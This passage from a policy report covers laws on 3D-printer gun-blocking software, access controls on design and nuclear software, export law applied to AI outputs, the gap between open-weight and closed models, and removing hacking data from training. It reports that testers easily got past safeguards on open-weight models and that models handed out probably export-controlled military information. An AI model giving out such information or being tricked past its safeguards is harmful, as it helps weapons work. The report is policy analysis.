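Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop sales that break the ban and recover the money, and anyone who suffers damage from a violation can sue. A civil penalty of $5,000 per product applies only to businesses that deal in guns, ammunition, gun parts or gun design files, so an electronics shop that sold a printer without the software would not have to pay it. Only buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can get an exemption, and the attorney general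 must approve each request in writing. Schools, hospitals and aircraft manufacturers have to buy printers with the software.

### California's AB 2047

California's law changed a great deal in its last few weeks. The version that two Senate committees examined in June set fixed deadlines and would have banned sales of unprotected printers from December 2029, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It would also have made it a crime to disable a printer's protective software to make guns.

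On 17 August lawmakers replaced the deadlines with a duty to wait for an industry standard. The summaries of each version in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) suggest that this amendment also removed the sales ban, and that another amendment on 28 August restored it. Both houses passed the bill three days later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September as part of a package described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026).

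GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for gun-blocking software. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements. The department can adopt ASTM's standard, change it or draw on another state's. The sales ban starts a year after the department publishes its requirements.

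If ASTM publishes no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking. If one appears just before then, the ban might not start until July 2032.

The final version makes it unlawful to sell an unprotected printer, but it sets no penalty and doesn't say who can sue, so officials would have to rely on more general laws. It also no longer makes disabling the software a crime.

The law became broader in other ways. The June version exempted printers made only for police, licensed gun manufacturers, or aerospace and engineering companies, as well as second-hand printers bought before the state published its list of approved models. The final text exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, although the department can add exceptions. *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, an article on the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo, noted that the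 amended bill now covered industrial machines.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A state agency, after a working group's advice | The state Department of Justice, after ASTM publishes |
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers, as an earlier state law defines them |
| Exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths, with written approval | Printers used only for entertainment props |
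| Penalties for selling an unprotected printer | Court orders, repayment and private lawsuits, plus $5,000 per product for gun businesses | None in the text |
| When the ban could start | About May 2029 | By July 2032, if ASTM publishes by July 2029 |
| What could prevent it | The working group finds it unfeasible | ASTM publishes no standard, or one that doesn't show it is feasible |

Stevenson thinks that reliable detection is impossible, that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard, and that the law will have no effect. In June, however, committee staff understood that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028. The August amendments have since given opponents of the law a strong reason to fight the standard itself.

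### Preventing a gun or punishing its maker

Supporters of blocking software want to stop people from printing guns in the first place. California already bars unlicensed people from printing them, but police usually learn of the crime only when they find the gun. The California Police Chiefs Association argues that blocking software could prevent some of these crimes. In New York, Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg told ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) that the state's law could be a "complete game changer".

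Everytown points to teenagers who print guns they are too young to buy. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the necessary technology already exists and that the bill would require manufacturers to use it. According to Everytown's *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D Printed Guns*, the bill's supporters also included the California Medical Association and the city of Los Angeles.

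David Tobin, who led much of the printing industry's campaign against the California bill, says that it "regulates a tool, not the crime", in Listek's words (*Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry*, 2026). Supporters of open design tools make the same argument.

The industry is divided, however. ABC7 New York reports that printer manufacturers helped write New York's law. The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation in both states, even though its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it mainly a political statement.

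The supporters have a good answer to Tobin, because a law against making guns does little to stop someone who doesn't expect to get caught. How many guns the software would prevent is much less certain. Both laws apply to sales, so people can keep using the printers they already own, and printers with the software could take years to replace them.

### False alarms and the missing accuracy figures

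Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Lieb that stricter software would block more harmless objects, such as pipes or a wall hanger that resembles a gun part. Other technology and civil rights groups gave toys and film props as further examples. California's exemption for props would not help a hobbyist who prints a toy blaster for a costume on the same printer they use for everything else.

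Guns are probably a tiny share of all print jobs, so even a low false alarm rate would interrupt many more honest users than gun makers, as with the chemists' service. When a screen holds a chemist's request, the chemist can wait for a reviewer, but neither printer law specifies what users can do if a printer blocks a job by mistake. A mistaken block would be a nuisance for a hobbyist printing a coat hook, but a small company that prints prosthetic limbs could lose an order.

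The June version of AB 2047 partly addressed this objection. It required the Department of Justice to set acceptable rates for both false alarms and missed guns, and barred it from demanding software that never missed one. The final law requires only "minimum performance standards", so the department may set such rates but does not have to.

Public Safety Committee staff expected the software to produce both false positives and false negatives, and could find no performance standards for it. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Everytown gives an error rate in the statements the two Senate committees quote.

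A useful accuracy test would include gun files that the developers had never used and a much larger set of harmless designs. The results would depend heavily on which harmless designs the testers chose, because software that never blocked a vase or a phone case might still block plumbing parts, power tools and toys. Testers should therefore report results for each type of object.

Counting files could also make the test look larger than it is, as counting requests did for ChemGuard-MS. If the software caught all 500 gun files in a test, but they were variants of only 20 basic designs, its true miss rate for new designs could be as high as 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, by the same rule of thumb.

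### Where the check takes place

EFF and its allies also object that the software would scan everything people print. They argue that printers lack the computing power to scan files, so manufacturers would have to upload customers' files to online services. A company might then have to send the design for an unreleased product to its printer's manufacturer before printing a prototype.

Neither law requires online scanning. The June version of AB 2047 described two ways to avoid it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). The printer's firmware could do the check, or the slicer could do it on the user's computer and the printer would accept jobs only from that slicer. The June version also allowed designs that worked with open-source software.

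Each option has drawbacks. Checking designs in the firmware might require a more powerful and expensive printer. Tying a printer to one slicer would stop people from using free or specialised alternatives, which helps explain why the Free Software Foundation and the repair company iFixit opposed the bill. The software would also need some form of the library on every machine. Storing measurements of each gun part instead of the design itself might be enough, but developers would have to show that nobody could rebuild the part from those measurements.

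The final texts leave these choices to the standard-setters. They also don't limit how long a manufacturer could keep customers' scanned files or what else it could do with them. Supporters could answer much of the privacy objection by adding those limits.

### Altered designs

Opponents, including EFF and the California Rifle & Pistol Association, say that people would alter gun designs until the software no longer recognised them. The association adds that criminals would ignore the rules while honest users paid more for their printers.

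Lawmakers expected people to try to evade the detection software. New York's working group must recommend ways to make evasion harder. The June version of California's bill would have required the software to detect modified copies of common gun files, and required developers to test how often people could get past it. It would not have required perfect detection.

Even if determined people could evade a screen, it might still stop a teenager who had downloaded a popular file and knew little about design. It would probably be less effective against organised sellers, who have more time and a reason to learn how to get around it. An AI design tool could make the screen less effective against the teenager too, if it gave him or her some of the sellers' skill. Estimating how much the screen would reduce gun crime requires knowing which group makes most of the printed guns that police recover.

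### Constitutional claims

Gun-rights groups argue that the laws conflict with the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that when the amendment covers someone's conduct, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The California Rifle & Pistol Association says AB 2047 raises serious concerns under this test because it restricts tools with many lawful uses. John Commerford of the National Rifle Association told Lieb that making guns at home is an American tradition as old as the country.

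Judiciary Committee staff found little reason to think that AB 2047 violated the Second Amendment. They noted that the Supreme Court has accepted conditions on the commercial sale of guns, and that the bill regulates the sale of machines that can make guns rather than guns themselves.

The staff were less sure about free speech. Making a manufacturer install particular software might count as compelled speech, and courts disagree about when code is speech, as the litigation over gun design files shows. The staff thought blocking software was arguably functional, because it is meant to control what the printer can print. A federal judge in Florida recently took a similar view of gun files, finding too little evidence that one distributor's files expressed anything. Still, the staff acknowledged that the state would be taking a new step by putting a limiting device on machines that can make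 much more than guns.

### File-sharing sites and AI design services

New York's budget also created crimes that could apply before a file reaches a printer. The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C* (2026) made it a misdemeanour, from late August 2026, to knowingly provide gun design files to anyone who lacks both a gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. The law makes an exception if the sender reasonably believes the recipient won't use the files illegally, and does not apply if both people are outside the state. Possessing the files is a crime only if the person intends to make an illegal weapon or pass the files to someone who shouldn't have them.

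The EFF post *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* warned during budget negotiations that researchers and journalists could face felony charges for sharing such files. The final offences are less serious, and the exception for reasonable belief should protect a researcher who sends a file to a trusted colleague.

California already allows civil lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute gun files to unlicensed residents. AB 2047 exempts people who share such files only to develop or test blocking software. Without that exemption, a developer could be sued for building the library that the software needs.

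These rules give file-sharing sites and AI design services a reason to screen for gun files, though they don't require it. New York's definition of a gun file covers any digital instructions that could program a printer or milling machine to make a gun or a major part of one, including instructions written by AI. A company whose AI model produced such a file for a customer in New York could be breaking the law if it acted knowingly. Knowledge may be hard to prove when the model serves thousands of customers and no one at the company reads its output.

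An AI design service could probably judge a part's purpose better than a printer could, because it would have the customer's request as well as the shape. A customer who asks for a tube to join two garden hoses, for example, has told the service something the shape alone doesn't show. The service could consider the two together, much as ChemGuard-MS does with a request and a compound, and pass doubtful cases to a person, though customers could still lie about what a part is for.

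A file-sharing site could check each design once, when someone uploads it, and a moderator could read the title and description. That would be much less intrusive than scanning every job on every printer. However, people who campaign for the right to print guns run their own file-sharing sites and are unlikely to screen designs voluntarily.

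## Whether limits on access hold

Screening works only if the owner of a service is willing to run it, so much depends on who can get a design tool. The five main forms of access control, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, differ most in what the owner can do after someone breaks the rules.

| Form | What the user does | Who enforces it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Accepts a list of banned uses | The owner, through the courts | The owner can end the licence, but the copy still works |
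| Registration before download | Gives a name and employer | The owner or the download site | The owner can refuse later downloads and has a name to pursue |
| Hosted use with logging | Sends every request to the owner's servers | The owner | The owner can close the account |
| Verified users | Proves identity, employer and purpose | The distributor | The distributor can end the licence and refuse new versions |
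| Government licensing | Gets official permission for a person, place and use | Export agencies and prosecutors | Fines or prison |

The order is only approximate. Closing an account cuts off access immediately, but a verified user who breaks the rules may still have a working copy on a laptop. Owners also combine the forms.

### Meta's chemistry models

Meta requires users to register and accept licence terms for a family of open chemistry models. The models quickly approximate slow quantum-mechanical calculations of how the atoms in a molecule behave, which could help a chemist find a more stable battery fluid.

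Meta lets people use, change and share the models for free, but its licence bans uses related to weapons, warfare, the nuclear industry and illegal drugs. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the models. According to the licence, Meta does not process any information about how people use the models. Meta would therefore probably learn of a breach from someone else, and might have to go to court in California to enforce the deletion.

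Some evidence suggests that licence restrictions on use are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's general-purpose models even though the licence prohibited military use.

Anyone downloading Meta's chemistry models must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. Meta does not offer the models in China, Russia, Belarus or countries under comprehensive sanctions. Registration may deter people who want to stay anonymous, and it gives investigators somewhere to start. But the licence lets registered users pass the models on under the same terms, and recipients don't have to register with Meta.

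The data behind the models contains over 100 million calculations and has a much more open licence, which allows almost any use as long as the user credits the source. A well-funded laboratory could train a similar model on this data without accepting Meta's ban on weapons work. The restrictions therefore mostly affect people who can't afford to train their own model.

### The voice-controlled gun turret

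A company that hosts a tool on its own servers can see what people do with it. For example, Meta's online demonstration of one of its chemistry models stores the structures users upload. Meta says it uses them to study how people use the model and where it needs to be more accurate. The same records could help to investigate misuse, but only if someone reviewed them for that purpose.

In January 2025, OpenAI cut off an engineer's access to its hosted service. The engineer, known online as STS 3D, had built a motorised mount that aimed and fired a rifle in response to his spoken commands. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the device used OpenAI's Realtime API to interpret them. A video of the rifle firing at nearby walls had spread widely on Reddit. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* quotes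 OpenAI as saying it had "proactively identified" the violation and told him to stop.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's monitoring would have found him without the video, so the case is weak evidence about whether monitoring catches users who don't publicize what they are doing. OpenAI had been supplying the voice control for a finished machine. Losing the account did not take away the rifle or its mount, and he could have looked for other speech software. If a company closes someone's account on a hosted design tool, that person can't make new designs with it but keeps any files already saved.

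### Nuclear simulation codes

The United States has controlled some nuclear design software for decades. MCNP, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through materials. Engineers use it for tasks such as designing radiation shields and checking that stored nuclear fuel is safe. The government controls it partly because it regards such software as "an enabling technology that can aid in proliferation activities", according to slides from RSICC, the centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that distributes MCNP.

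An engineer in France who wants to model a container for spent fuel has to register with RSICC using her employer's email and postal address. She then writes a first-person statement of everything she plans to do with the program she is requesting. Her request goes through an export control review and a separate review of whether it could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. RSICC also checks her employer against government lists of banned organisations.

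RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code* lets only the successful applicant use the program, and only for the stated use while she works for the same employer. Computer staff who could open the program need licences too. If she moves to another organisation and applies again, she must first prove that she got rid of her old copy, with photographs of the broken discs if it came on disc.

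Citizens of countries outside an approved list face a stricter process. RSICC may let some of them use the software only on its own secure server, where they can run simulations without getting a copy of the program.

This is much closer to real verification than a sign-up form. The FBI, the Energy Department's inspector general and the US Attorney General's office have used the records in investigations, according to *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center* (Valentine, 2024).

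*The Department of Energy's Control of Nuclear Reactor Safety Software Codes* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2021) says that federal investigations found foreign organisations that had US nuclear technology, were using it or intended to use it. On several occasions they had obtained it improperly or perhaps illegally. Officials thought a third party had most likely passed it on. The inspector general found that controls at the sites it reviewed worked as intended, but that nobody coordinated oversight across the department. The full report is not public, so it is hard to say how often foreign organisations obtained the technology improperly or how much it mattered.

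Government licensing adds criminal penalties. An employee of Universities Space Research Association, a NASA contractor, was sentenced to 20 months in prison after exporting aeronautics software developed by the US Army to a Chinese university on a US trade restriction list, according to Baker Botts' *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of U.S. Contractor for Export Control Violations*. He also embezzled at least $161,000 from the licence sales. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the contractor because the association had quickly reported the violations and cooperated, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Declines to Prosecute Contractor After Employee Illegally Exported Software to China* (2025).

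A prison sentence is a much stronger deterrent than losing an account, and leniency for companies that come forward encourages them to report their own staff. But neither gets the software back once someone has a copy, so even the strictest control then depends on that person's honesty or fear of getting caught.

### How export controls treat software and drawings

Export controls cover software and information as well as equipment. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that control lists treat software and "technology" separately. Software can be listed because it fits a technical description, or because it was specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology means the information needed for those purposes, including blueprints, engineering designs and manuals.

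Export controls on technology apply only if the information is needed to reach the performance or function that put the item on the list. A drawing of a bracket for a listed missile might need a licence if the missile could not reach its listed range without that bracket, but a drawing of a shelf bracket would not. Software on general sale is usually exempt, as are basic scientific research and information in the public domain. An engineer may therefore be free to export an ordinary CAD program but need a licence to export a file made with it.

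In the United States, the rules depend on the field:

- **Nuclear.** The Energy Department controls MCNP and several other codes. It also requires specific permission to help foreigners with the most sensitive work, such as enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel.
- **Missiles and drones.** The State Department controls technical data for military systems, and the Commerce Department covers dual-use ones. A design for a small drone made from shop-bought parts is less likely to need a licence than one for a long-range military aircraft.
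- **Advanced manufacturing.** Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory place its 3D printing work under the Commerce Department's rules. Controls can cover software and drawings for restricted equipment even when an ordinary machine shop could make the parts.

The slides also list MCNP training for foreign nationals under the Energy Department's rules, so teaching someone to use a program can require permission too. Sharing controlled information with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States.

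Some access checks start with a form, such as Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Export Control Questionnaire*, which asks people who want to use certain software whether their work involves nuclear facilities, missiles, rockets or uncrewed aircraft. If an honest engineer ticks a box, the centre can find out whether the work needs a licence, but someone with a secret weapons project would probably leave the boxes blank.

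Catch-all rules can cover unlisted software too, but officials have trouble detecting software transfers because an emailed file doesn't pass through customs inspection and may leave no trace outside the sender's and recipient's computers. SIPRI says that authorities need methods such as specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

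### When an AI model's answer is an export

It is unclear how US export law treats technical information that an AI model writes and nobody has written down before. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing controls cover this information because the legal definitions depend on what it is for, not on who or what produced it. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* applies similar reasoning to training data, which may count as controlled technical data if it reveals the performance of listed military systems.

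The Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment to models from four leading US developers. It worked with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items its rules cover. Every model gave information, in at least one category, that the State Department would probably control. The institute has not published the categories, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test does not show that they would help anyone build a weapon.

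If a closed model gives export-controlled information to someone abroad, the *Just Security* article says the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model. The user can't be the exporter because they receive the information. Civil penalties don't require intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. The article does not cover open-weight models, whose developers may not know who is asking.

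Developers could argue that their models mostly repeat public information. This defence is good when an answer closely matches a textbook. It is weaker when a model combines scattered facts into a new design, or when the facts came from a website that doesn't meet the State Department's narrow definition of the public domain, and the model's private reply to one customer doesn't count as a publication.

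Complying with export controls would be difficult because an expert may need hours to decide whether a document is controlled, and the answer also depends on who receives it. A company might need no licence to send a design to a Canadian in Canada, but could be barred from sending the same design to a Russian in Russia. A model can't reliably distinguish between these recipients, since users can lie about where they are.

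Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared. The article recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, taking account of what foreign models can already do. That seems more workable than having a chatbot classify every engineering answer, although regulators would still have to say which technologies are the most sensitive.

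### How long a closed model stays ahead

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that the safeguards on recent open-weight models hardly hindered its testers.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) compared their scores on an index that combines many tests in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the major open releases that Raschka highlights were two to six months behind when they came out. Mozilla's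 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months, using figures from Epoch AI.

The gap also varies by skill. In its July analysis of hacking tests, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. When Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came out that month, British and American government testers judged it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

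On at least one design task, the open model K3.1 Pro scores close to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports a test in which models rebuilt three-dimensional objects as CAD code from pictures. K3.1 Pro scored 92.7%, against 96.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The task is closer to redrawing a part than to inventing one, and these results include no similar comparison for chemistry. But someone who only needed help with redrawing would lose little by using the open model.

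These figures suggest that restricting a closed general-purpose model may delay access to its capabilities by a few months. That is enough time to warn chemical suppliers or fix a gap in a screening program, but probably not to pass a law. A developer can start preparing earlier if it tests the model long before release. Restricting specialist tools may cause no delay, because many are already open.

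Size puts some limit on the use of the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so many people will use it through a hosting company. That company could keep logs and close accounts, even though Moonshot can't recall the weights. A government or a well-funded group could buy or rent its own hardware, so size restricts amateurs more than the users who would gain most from design help.

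### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Unlike an account ban, this safeguard stays with the model when someone downloads it. Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro provides an unusually clear measurement, although it concerns hacking, not physical design.

During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and learns from what works. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

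It then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in, on a test of exploiting real software flaws. The version with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Removing the data therefore doubled the failure rate, but the released model could still do most of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so removing the data cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since that model.

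The most likely reason is that general programming skill carries over to hacking. A model that understands how a program works has much of what it needs to find mistakes in it. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid having an open model push the limits of hacking ability. By its count, DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro did not give people a better hacking tool than they could already download.

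Removing dangerous information from training data may not prevent misuse of physical design tools, because legitimate work needs much of the same knowledge. A developer could delete every paper about nerve agents from a chemistry model's training data, but the model would still need data on toxicity to help a drug company. Removing data would be even less useful for machine parts, because the mechanics of a pump are the same whatever it pumps. It should work better for specific facts that a model can't infer from general knowledge, such as an unusual manufacturing step that only a few documents describe.

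Users who have the missing documents can also restore some of the knowledge by retraining an open-weight model on them or supplying them as input. Data removal therefore offers more protection against a novice who doesn't know what is missing than against a weapons programme that already has the documents.

### What honest users pay

The nuclear codes are strictly controlled but still have many legitimate users. RSICC has more than 15,000 active customers from over 100 countries. It distributed 3,861 software packages in the 2023 financial year, 38% of them to universities, and has sent out more than 26,000 copies of MCNP since 2010. These totals don't include people who were refused, gave up halfway through or never applied.

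Foreign users face the most trouble. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises people who aren't US citizens to avoid possible delays by requesting the version without source code. They can run simulations, but can't read the code to check a method or change it to try a new one. In November 2001 an export control office also had the MCNP user manual taken off all public websites, according to an archived Los Alamos page. That would have made it harder for a student to learn the program before applying for a copy.

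Broad licence terms can also exclude useful work. Meta's ban on nuclear applications appears to cover a chemist's work on treating radioactive waste, and its ban on controlled substances could worry a company developing a safer painkiller. A cautious lawyer might tell both not to use the models, even though the terms would not stop someone designing a poison.

Open-weight models avoid many of these problems. AISI points out that a laboratory running one can keep its data private and rely on the model not to change or disappear. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A similar difference in design work would matter little to a large drug company, but it could determine whether a small university group can afford to run 1,000 designs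 or only 20.
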